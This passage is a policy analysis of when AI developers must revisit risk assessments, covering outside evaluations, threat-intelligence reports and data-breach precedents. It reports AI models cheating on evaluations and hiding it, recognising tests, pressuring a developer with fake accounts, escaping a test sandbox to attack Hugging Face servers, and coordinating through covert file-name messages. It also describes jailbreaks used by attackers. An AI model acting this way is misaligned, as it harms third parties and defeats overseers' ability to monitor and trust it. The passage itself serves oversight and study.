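De Moor and Ziegler say they don't dispute OpenAI's results. OpenAI had warned that its scores were probably lower bounds, since better software around the model could raise them. The warning was correct, but OpenAI didn't say how much higher the real figure might be. A developer that relies on a low score needs some idea of how much higher it could be.

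OpenAI didn't visibly retest GPT-5 or change its rating. Seven months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) presented the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability. The card described these safeguards as building on those for GPT-5.3 Codex, so they are weak evidence that OpenAI was responding to XBOW.

The EU's rules had just begun to apply when XBOW published its article. The article triggered the duty to look, because it concerned OpenAI's own model, and probably the duty to review, because it contradicted a comparison in OpenAI's assessment. OpenAI could have reviewed the rating by testing GPT-5 in a similar agent. If the model had stayed below High, OpenAI could have kept the rating and recorded the new reason for it. If the model had reached High, OpenAI would have had to revise the rating and probably to act by adding that tier's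 safeguards.

### A test that was too easy

A test stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete with 80 percent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised that to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even this faster trend and began to exceed the limits of the institute's tests, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

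AISI responded by building harder tests. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports on the hardest so far, a simulated network with stronger security controls than AISI's earlier networks and no deliberately planted way in. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* had compared that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on easier tasks.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
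|---|---|---|
| Irregular: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Irregular: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| AISI: Zero Energy | Never solved | Solved in every completed run |

The two models look similar on Irregular's network tasks, but scores can't exceed 100 percent, so the test can't show how far ahead Astra is. This could matter for the EU Code's exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on certain light tests. If both models score 100 percent, the new one meets that condition even if it is much more capable.

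AISI's result doesn't contradict OpenAI, which had already said it could not rule out that Astra reached Critical, its top tier. That tier includes models that can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy tests something close to this ability. But AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so its result doesn't show what an ordinary user could achieve.

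Whether OpenAI has to review anything depends on the assumptions it recorded when it accepted Astra's risks. Irregular had found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. If OpenAI relied on that limit, Zero Energy is a good reason to reconsider that decision. If it assumed that Astra was at the Critical level, the new result confirms the assumption and OpenAI has nothing to revise. AISI published on 1 December 2026, so it is too early to judge OpenAI's response.

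### Models that cheat or recognise the test

A score can also be misleading if the model cheats during the test. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of software task, in hours of work for a human expert, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

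METR's estimate depended on how it treated these attempts. Counting them as failures gave about 11 hours, excluding them gave 71 hours (95 percent confidence interval: 13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI, to conclude that the model had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement.

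AISI found cheating in all five frontier models it checked during cyber tests, and when asked afterwards, the models admitted it less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

Testers can often find cheating in the logs, but it is harder to tell whether a model behaved well because it had noticed it was being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in two of 1,000 test conversations, a rate of 0.2 percent. The developer then learns that the model recognised 600 of them as tests, and that both failures were among the other 400. The best estimate for real use is now 0.5 percent. If the model had recognised 990, only 10 conversations would be left, too few for a useful estimate.

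During an AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Anthropic and AISI both found it the most aggressive model tested, and newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree on whether the newer models improved because of better training, which would give users some protection, or because they recognised the evaluation, which would give them none.

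More realistic tests could help settle such disputes. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes a method that replays earlier conversations with a new model before its release. OpenAI found that the method improved its risk estimates and made models less likely to recognise a test. It published the method ten days before METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it was not responding to that evaluation. The method also doesn't update older risk conclusions unless OpenAI repeats the tests behind them.

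Evidence that a model recognises when it is being tested triggers the duty to review, because the EU Code lists damage to the external validity of past tests as an example of reasonable grounds for review. The developer may also have to revise its report to give those tests less weight. The duty to act is less clear, since doubt about a test isn't evidence that a model is dangerous. But a developer with no other evidence that the model is safe can hardly keep relying on a test it no longer trusts.

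### Anthropic's reports and METR's reviews

Outside evaluators sometimes get a developer to change its record. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It assessed the 11 February version and one that Anthropic sent on 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the later version. In May, METR (2026) published a review of another Anthropic report and an update to that review, and again expected changes to the public version. The review covered automated research and development, the risk that AI takes over much of the work of building more capable AI.

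The second review used a lot of private material. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. An outsider with only the published report would have found it much harder to tell what needed changing.

METR's next review was more critical of how Anthropic had presented its evidence. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. It was less certain in a fuller, private version, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested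 that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving is too uncertain to settle a dispute about whether the pace has passed a twofold threshold. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's separate assessment, for which METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. Scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable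 analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

This disagreement triggers the duty to revise even though METR accepts the overall conclusion, because under the EU Code that duty depends on the justification, not the level of risk. If Anthropic's justification relied on the threshold not having been crossed, Anthropic would need a different one. If the threshold was only an early warning, crossing it should lead to closer study but needn't change the rating.

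The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, predicts that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He would rather see companies honour their thresholds even then. That seems right for reviews, because a developer that skips a review whenever a crossing looks harmless is assuming the model is safe without checking.

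### When the news is good

Outside tests can also suggest that a model is less dangerous than people feared. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot planned to release the model's weights within days, after which nobody could have recalled them.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 well behind the leading models. In 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, it never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious result. The most capable models did so in 20 tasks on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

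The same assessment found that Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't prevent the attempts. The institutes concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once it had initial access. The simulation had no active defenders, so real networks may be harder to attack.

A developer in Moonshot's position might want to use the reassuring half of these results to lower its risk rating. The EU Code allows this but doesn't require it, because Measure 7.6 applies only when evidence undermines the case for accepting the risks. There is a fair argument for treating good and bad news alike. A developer that ignores reassuring evidence will keep restrictions that protect nobody, and excessive caution has drawbacks, as researchers found when Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked.

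But failures in a test prove less than successes. One completed attack shows that a model can carry out that attack. If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten, a tester who made ten attempts would see no successes about 35 percent of the time. A model that fails now might also succeed later with better tools, as XBOW's work with GPT-5 suggests. The developer also has a commercial reason to accept favorable results quickly.

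Good behaviour is even harder to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured by GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. METR said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection.

A credible alarming result should be enough to start a review, even if it comes from a small study, because checking it is a small burden compared with missing a real danger. A developer can reasonably wait for stronger evidence before reopening a cautious conclusion. Once a review is under way, the developer should weigh all the evidence by its quality, whether it is alarming or reassuring. If several strong outside tests found that a model gave novices no real help with a weapon, the developer would be entitled to lower the model's risk rating.

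### Who controls access and publication

XBOW did not need permission to publish because it had tested a product that anyone could buy. Evaluators who want to see a model without its safeguards, or to read internal data, need the developer to give them access. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI in September 2026.

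Even an evaluator with access may be unable to check a fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI couldn't properly test the final version of the safeguards. The newsletter argues that such evaluations have limited use if a company has no obligation to listen.

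Developers also negotiate what evaluators may publish, and the terms differ considerably.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator gets | The developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The model, its raw reasoning and some internal information | OpenAI had to approve the text and could legally block conclusions based on non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Access similar to an employee's | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions |
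| OpenAI's embedded assessors, announced November 2026 | Access within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Outside evaluators under the EU Code | The most capable released version and the one with the fewest safeguards | Normally no delay beyond 30 business days |

METR says that it and OpenAI both understood OpenAI's review of the June text as a check for confidential material, and that the review led to no changes in the text's conclusions. METR still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

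The October agreement is stronger. Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto what they publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't share everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

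A developer's power to redact an outside assessment can matter almost as much as a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was trying to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to say when those conclusions depended on redacted evidence. Readers therefore know what METR concluded but can't check most of the reasons, and another research group can't repeat the work.

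The EU Code gives evaluators some protection against delay by limiting it to 30 business days, or about six weeks. A developer may take longer only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. How the limit applies to redactions is less clear. An evaluator could argue that a permanent redaction delays publication well past the limit. The developer would answer that the limit protects findings, not trade secrets the evaluator saw during testing. That answer is reasonable if the redaction covers a training method, but not if it covers a test score that shows a model is dangerous.

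None of these limits affects the developer's duty to review. If METR privately tells Anthropic that a model has probably crossed a threshold, Anthropic is aware of the finding that day, regardless of what is later published.

### Whether outsiders would set the agenda

Developers can object that a duty to respond to every new test would let outsiders decide what their safety teams work on. A full evaluation can take a month, so if outside groups published one notable test a month, a developer that ran a full evaluation each time would be evaluating almost constantly. Companies that sell security products, as XBOW does, would have an incentive to publish alarming results, and a competitor could publish them too. Staff might spend their time on the risk that had attracted the most attention instead of the most serious one.

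The usual reply is that most results are not material, because a result matters only if it weakens a reason the developer relied on. XBOW's finding is material if OpenAI accepted GPT-5's risks because it believed the model was poor at hacking. A test showing stronger hacking ability would not matter to a developer that already assumes the worst about its model's ability and relies on safeguards. Many results should need only a short note explaining why they don't change the risk assessment.

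This reply works for expensive retests but not for reading the research, since a developer can't tell whether a result is material until someone has looked at it. It also lets the developer decide which results are material. Outsiders can't easily challenge that decision, because they usually haven't seen the reasons in the Model Report. The AI Office has seen them, and it could ask for the short notes and compare them with the report.

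Some outside influence over a developer's testing agenda is also desirable. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that third-party assessments "protect against blind spots", which a developer can't plan tests for because it doesn't know about them. A developer can reasonably refuse to let outsiders choose its tests every month, but it has a much weaker case for refusing when an outsider has tested the developer's model, published the method, and obtained a result that the developer's risk conclusion had ruled out.

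## Threat-intelligence reports about how attackers use AI

Threat-intelligence reports provide some information about how many people are trying to misuse a model and how they go about it, which laboratory tests of what the model can do don't show. A typical report describes who the attackers probably were, whom they targeted, how they got in and what tools they used. Many also list indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses and file names that other organisations can look for in their own records.

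A report's contents depend on who writes it. An AI developer can read what the attacker asked and what the model answered, but may never learn whether the attack succeeded. Security companies such as CrowdStrike and government agencies such as the FBI hear from the victims, so they can see the damage, but they often can't tell which model the attacker used. Google and Microsoft are better placed than most because they run AI models and also defend their customers' networks.

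### The espionage campaign that used Claude

The best-known report by a developer is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It concerns a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The law firm Paul, Weiss summarises the main findings in *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large Scale AI Orchestrated Cyberattack*. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security firm testing its clients' defences. Claude then carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation by itself.

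That percentage attracted the most attention, but it is hard to interpret because Anthropic didn't explain how it had measured the work, and people still made the most important decisions, such as which targets to pursue and when to start extracting data. If the figure means the group needed only 10 to 20 percent of the usual human effort, the same staff could run five to ten times as many campaigns. A developer that had estimated the number of attacks from the number of skilled attackers would then have to raise its estimate.

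Outside experts had doubts about Anthropic's report. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, which other organisations needed to check whether the group had attacked them. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, didn't believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Anthropic's account supports some of this scepticism. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, the group relied mostly on ordinary open-source hacking tools, and Claude sometimes claimed to have stolen passwords that didn't work.

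Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and shared its findings with governments and other companies. It also updated its detection systems, added new classifiers and began developing tools to catch such campaigns earlier, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*. These steps fall under the duty to act. Anthropic didn't announce a change to its risk conclusion for any model.

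Whether Anthropic should have changed a risk assessment because of the campaign depends on what the assessment had assumed. If Anthropic accepted the risk because it expected Claude to refuse this kind of work, the campaign undermined that reason. If it expected some attackers to get through and relied on catching them, its reason held up better. But it caught these attackers after they had broken into several targets, so it would still have had to ask whether its monitoring was fast enough. The public doubts about its report make no difference here, because Anthropic had the transcripts.

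The EU Code also lists incidents involving a "similar model" among the possible grounds for updating a Model Report, so the campaign could give OpenAI or Google grounds to update their reports as well. Anthropic warned that attackers could exploit other models with similar capabilities in the same way. A competitor had to rely on the public account, despite the doubts about it, but could easily test the central claim by posing as a security firm and giving its own model the same kinds of task. If the model carried out the tasks, the competitor would have evidence about its own product and could no longer dismiss the report as marketing.

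### The warnings of November and December 2026

A year later, the evidence came from victims of attacks. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which describes a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", which are programs that let a language model run a whole attack and were originally meant for authorised security tests. The most prominent is Artex, which attackers reportedly used against the European Commission in October.

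The NCSC found that AI tools give attackers "no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker already has, but also that they contribute to "an uplift in capability". The agency probably means that the individual techniques are old, but attackers can now apply them much faster, more thoroughly and at little cost. It thinks ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen.

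On 5 December the FBI followed with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). (A presidential order directs US agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) The FBI says the campaigns began in October or earlier, and it lists about 100 internet addresses that attackers used. It also warns that these attacks quickly combine several minor configuration mistakes to take control of a system. A developer that tests only whether its model can find and exploit one serious flaw would miss that ability.

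Neither warning blames a particular developer. The NCSC attributes the low cost of the attacks to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to commercial models. Developers that publish their models' weights can't ban an account or add a filter once an attacker has a copy, so a risk conclusion that relied on the model's trained refusals looks weak. Developers that keep their weights private have to consider whether the resellers are selling access to their models, which would undermine a risk conclusion that relies on customer checks.

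The warnings also affect any developer that assumed few people would attempt automated attacks, since that assumption can go out of date quickly. When the NCSC published its annual report on 3 November, experts had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later the agency reported that the rise had begun in September. Victims need time to notice and report an attack, so if the latest figures show no rise, that is only weak evidence that attacks aren't increasing.

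### When another developer has the incident

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The incident shows how an event at one company can undermine other companies' conclusions about risk, even though no criminal was involved.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of difficult hacking tasks, with some safeguards turned off. The models were looking for the answers to the tasks when they escaped through an internal service for downloading software, found Hugging Face passwords on the internet, and ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers. They also left each other messages and divided up the work, although they were supposed to work separately.

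Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had missed several warning signs. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test. OpenAI disclosed in its technical report that the on-call team had advised that the test could continue.

Other developers run similar tests on similar models, and some of them probably made the same assumptions.

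| Possible assumption | What happened at OpenAI | What another developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| A model in a test can't reach the internet | Models exploited unknown flaws in the download service | Have its strongest model attack the equivalent service |
| Models in separate tests work alone | They exchanged messages through file and folder names | Search shared storage for such messages |
| A model gives up on an impossible task | 93 percent of the tasks discussed in the messages came from the 22 percent that no OpenAI model had ever solved | Compare its models' behaviour on solvable and unsolvable tasks |
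| Staff will stop a test that goes wrong | Staff let one continue after an alert | Review how it handled its own past alerts |

By 31 July, ten days after OpenAI disclosed its role, Anthropic had disclosed three breaches of its own (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). Anthropic eventually scanned about 481 million transcripts. It identified four tests, all built by the same outside partner, in which its models had reached the internet, according to *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026). Models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during tests that summer. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in most of the cases across the four companies, the models got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

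These similar-looking incidents may have different causes. OpenAI's models defeated a barrier by exploiting previously unknown flaws, which is evidence of unusual ability. Four failures in tests from one supplier suggest that the supplier set up the tests badly. Under the Code, two models are probably "similar" if they share whatever caused the incident, and a developer usually has to check its model to find out. The incident at OpenAI therefore gave other developers a strong reason to check, but their duty to revise depended on what they found.

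The need to reassess also depends on which risk conclusion is in question. A conclusion that a powerful model is safe to test internally because the test environment is sealed clearly needs reassessment after July 2026. Conclusions about models on sale are less affected, because OpenAI's models were running without the safeguards that customers' versions have. But a developer might have claimed in its Model Report that its model doesn't attack outside systems unless someone tells it to. That claim is about the model's tendencies rather than its filters, so OpenAI's experience is good reason to doubt it for any model trained in a similar way.

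OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, and warns in its technical report that attackers may start using groups of cooperating agents themselves. If they do, developers will also have to change their assumptions about attackers.

### If attackers already have something else

To judge how much harm its model adds, a developer has to decide what to compare the model with. This is known as the baseline problem. The more attackers can already do without the model, the less harm it seems to add. A developer could therefore respond to the NCSC's warning by saying that it concerns other companies' models. It could argue that attackers are already doing well with cheap open models, so its own model adds little, and withdrawing it or strengthening its filters wouldn't protect anyone. Anthropic argued along these lines about Fable 5 when it showed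 that weaker models could find the same flaws.

There is good evidence for the developer's view. Eric Loui, an analyst at CrowdStrike, described dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. In *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, Johnson (2026) quotes him on the open models many of these groups use: "These are older models, the safeguards are easy to overcome." In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave the agent little more than a target, and within 90 minutes it had found and exploited a flaw that exposed the organisation's database. An attacker who can do this with a free model has little reason to try to get around the safeguards on a better one.

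A regulator could draw the opposite conclusion from the same attack. The developer had estimated how skilled its attackers would be and how much they could achieve with a modest model. Real attackers exceeded that estimate because good software around a model makes up for some of its weaknesses. If an old model in such software can break into a clinic in 90 minutes, the developer's newer model may be able to do much more in the same software than the developer's tests suggested.

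The earlier hospital example shows how much the added risk depends on the difference between the models. Suppose attackers with an open model succeed 2 percent of the time, and 1 percent of attackers get past the safeguards on the developer's stronger model. The table shows how many successful attacks the stronger model adds each year.

| Attackers a year | Stronger model succeeds 3% of the time | Stronger model succeeds 25% of the time |
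|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| 2,000 | 0.2 | 4.6 |

With 200 attackers and a small advantage over the open model, the estimate is well below the developer's limit of 0.2 attacks a year, even though the attackers have become more capable. The same advantage raises the estimate to the limit if there are 2,000 attackers. The baseline argument therefore lowers the estimate, but the number of attackers still matters unless the model gives them no advantage at all.

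The best way to settle the dispute is to run the developer's model and a good open model in the same attack software against realistic targets. Similar results would support the developer's case, as would forensic evidence that attackers with access to both kept using the open model. The regulator's case would be stronger if attackers switched to the developer's model whenever they got past its safeguards, or paid resellers for access to it. The existing resale market is some evidence for the regulator's case, though buyers may just want to avoid running an open model themselves.

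Recent tests support the regulator's position where targets are well defended. British and American testers found that the open model Kimi K3 got much less far through a simulated company network than the best American models did. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the NCSC's response on 1 December to the news that two models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, which the agency called "a significant step up in cyber capability". The developer of a model that strong can reasonably say that the model adds little to attacks on neglected systems with old flaws, but would have to test it before saying the same about attacks on a well-run bank.

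### How good the evidence has to be

Most threat-intelligence reports don't meet the standards of research. The NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks, but the coverage of its statement gives no figures for before or after September. The FBI didn't identify the culprits or the government agencies they had targeted (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Security companies also disagree about the size of the problem. Some are turning clients away because they can't keep up with attacks that they attribute to AI, while others dispute this account (Kobie, 2026, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*).

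The reports are also selective. A developer can describe only the attackers it catches, and agencies hear mostly about attacks that victims notice. The frameworks that worry the NCSC are easy to detect, so it may be missing attackers who are harder to spot. Closer investigation also finds more cases. Anthropic devoted its November 2025 report to a single group, while the malware catalogue Malpedia links 37 labelled groups to the company's September 2026 report. The increase may partly reflect more misuse and partly a larger or better investigation.

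Almost everyone who writes these reports benefits from alarming readers. Security companies sell protection, agencies want organisations to fix their systems, and a developer that exposes a spy ring advertises its vigilance and the power of its model. But these writers often have good reasons for leaving out details, such as protecting victims or an investigation, so a developer shouldn't dismiss a report just because it is vague.

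A report is more likely to amount to reasonable grounds under the EU Code if it contradicts something specific in the developer's justification. A report that attacks are rising is a serious matter for a developer that had assumed 200 attackers, but means little to one that had already assumed thousands. A report is also more likely to qualify if it agrees with reports from organizations with different interests and sources. The NCSC, the FBI and CrowdStrike all describe attackers handing much of the work to AI agents, so a developer would struggle to justify assuming that this is rare.

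Connecting a report to a particular model is harder. The FBI's list of addresses can help a victim confirm an attack, but it doesn't show which model the attacker used. The developer can investigate this better than anyone because it has the logs. It could search them for the addresses on the FBI's list, for the word "artex", which the attackers sometimes left in their traffic, and for the instructions that Artex normally sends to a model.

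A match would be strong evidence that attackers were using the developer's model, though the FBI cautions that addresses pass from one user to another and need checking. Finding no match would tell the developer less, because a reseller's account would hide the attacker's address. But the search might take only a day, so a vague warning doesn't justify skipping it.

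## Data security: published vulnerabilities and the duty to keep up

Data-security regulators have spent years applying phrases like those in the EU Code. When criminals steal customers' records through an already published flaw, the regulator has to decide when the company should have known about the flaw and how quickly it should have responded.

In Europe the main rule is Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain kept after leaving the EU. It requires "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to protect personal data. When choosing them, a company has to consider the state of the art, the cost, how it uses the data and the risk to people. Where appropriate, it also needs a process for regularly testing whether the measures work. The state of the art is only one of these factors, whereas signatories of the EU Code have to test their models with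 methods that are at least state of the art.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, relies mainly on Congress's 1938 ban on "unfair" business practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. The FTC treats failing to provide reasonable data security as an unfair practice.

### Equifax and the 48-hour patch

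Equifax, a credit bureau, held data on more than 200 million Americans. On 9 March 2017 its security team received an alert from US-CERT, a government cybersecurity team, about a critical flaw in an open-source tool for building web applications. A free patch was available, and the press soon reported that hackers were exploiting the flaw.

According to the FTC's account of its complaint, the team forwarded the alert to more than 400 employees and told those responsible for the software to patch it within 48 hours, as company policy required. But the team didn't alert the employee responsible for a vulnerable part of the portal where consumers disputed their credit records. Within a week Equifax scanned its network for the flaw, but the scan missed the portal because Equifax had configured the scanner badly.

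Equifax didn't discover the mistake for more than four months. In late July its security team blocked some suspicious traffic on the portal, saw more the next day and took the portal offline. By then the attackers, helped by administrator passwords that Equifax had stored in plain text, had reached dozens of unrelated databases and stolen about 145 million Social Security numbers.

In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million. This included $300 million for a fund to compensate consumers, $175 million for states and territories, and a $100 million civil penalty to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The FTC could not impose a civil penalty of its own in such a case.

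Equifax had read the warning, ordered the repair and checked its network. The FTC's complaint was largely that it had done these things badly and, according to the FTC's press release, had not followed up to make sure that employees carried out the order. An AI developer could fail in the same way by testing a new jailbreak on the wrong version of its model and recording that the filters had blocked it. A regulator that asked only whether the developer had reviewed the finding would miss the failure.

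### What British companies should have known

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), publishes detailed reasons for its fines. Three of its cases show what it accepts as evidence that a company should have known better.

| Company | Fine | What went wrong | Evidence of what it should have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Airways, 2020 | £20 million | Attackers got in with a supplier's login and stole card details | Public guidance from 2014 to 2018, and the airline's own policy |
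| Advanced, 2025 | £3,076,320 | Attackers probably used a flaw that had had a patch for two years | The patch, a government alert, a severity score of 10 out of 10 and a 14-day patching rule |
| Capita, 2025 | £14 million | Attackers spread through its systems while it was slow to respond to an alert | Established security standards, at least three earlier warnings and its own response target |

The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2020) to British Airways describes an attack that began in June 2018. The attackers logged in to the airline's network with the password of someone at a supplier. Of the 243 applications available through the same remote-access gateway, 13 lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The attackers then broke out of the restricted part of the network, found an administrator's password in a plain text file, and changed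 the airline's website so that it sent customers' card details to a site the attackers controlled.

No published warning described this attack as a whole, so the ICO matched the attack's steps to older guidance. In 2016, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommended multi-factor authentication "whenever possible". That year Citrix, which made the remote-access software, co-wrote a paper on how to stop users from breaking out of it, a problem the paper called "application jailbreaking". In February 2018, Britain's NCSC advised against storing passwords in plain text.

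The ICO accepted that its own guidance and the NCSC's were not "prescriptive requirements", and it said other measures could have replaced multi-factor authentication. But the airline hadn't shown that it had considered any. Its own policy required multi-factor authentication for all remote access, and the airline justified the exception with an old risk assessment it could no longer find.

British Airways objected that the ICO was judging it with hindsight and that the attackers were sophisticated. The ICO agreed that it must "avoid reasoning purely with the benefit of hindsight" and should consider only risks that the company knew of or could reasonably have identified. It mostly kept to this, although it cited a Citrix blog post from April 2019, more than seven months after the attack ended. The 2016 paper supports the same point. A regulator would have to be more careful with dates in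 an AI case, because an adequate test may become obsolete within months.

The airline also argued that its industry shouldn't have to meet the same security standards as others. The ICO rejected this, much as the court in *The T.J. Hooper* refused to let tug owners set their own standard of care.

In Capita's case, some of the warnings were about its own systems. The ICO's *Capita fined 14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025) reports that the company had failed to separate its administrator accounts properly, which let an intruder move from one system to another. Capita didn't fix this despite at least three warnings. When the attack came, an alert went off within ten minutes, but Capita, whose security team was understaffed, took 58 hours to respond appropriately, against a target of one hour.

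Equifax, British Airways and Capita all fell short of rules they had written for themselves. Under the New York and California AI laws, the risk of doing the same would give a cautious company a reason to promise less. A company has less to gain from promising less under Article 32 of the GDPR. Even if British Airways had deleted its policy, the ICO could still have relied on the published guidance.

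### How a software flaw gets a deadline

The case against Advanced shows most clearly how a regulator can turn a duty to take "appropriate measures" into a deadline. In August 2022, attackers stole data on 79,404 people from Advanced, which supplies software to the National Health Service. The data included instructions for getting into the homes of 890 of those people. The attack also disrupted services such as the NHS 111 helpline. Investigators concluded that the attackers had probably used Zerologon, a flaw that lets an intruder take administrator control of a Windows network.

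The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) sets out how public the flaw was:

- On 11 August 2020 Microsoft released a patch and detailed instructions.
- In September 2020 the security company Qualys published steps for fixing the flaw. Advanced already used Qualys's scanner on its corporate network, but not on its healthcare systems.
- On 25 September 2020 the NCSC warned that attackers were exploiting the flaw and told organisations to install the updates as soon as possible.
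- NIST gave it a CVSS severity score of 10.0, the highest possible.

The ICO then turned to Cyber Essentials, a British certification scheme. Members have to install an update within 14 days if it fixes a flaw that scores 7 or above, or one that the vendor calls critical or high risk. Counting from Microsoft's release, the 14 days ended on 25 August 2020, almost two years before the attack. The ICO quoted the January 2022 version of the scheme, but the patch was already 17 months old by then. Although Advanced's healthcare systems weren't certified under the scheme, the ICO used it as evidence of what Article 32 required.

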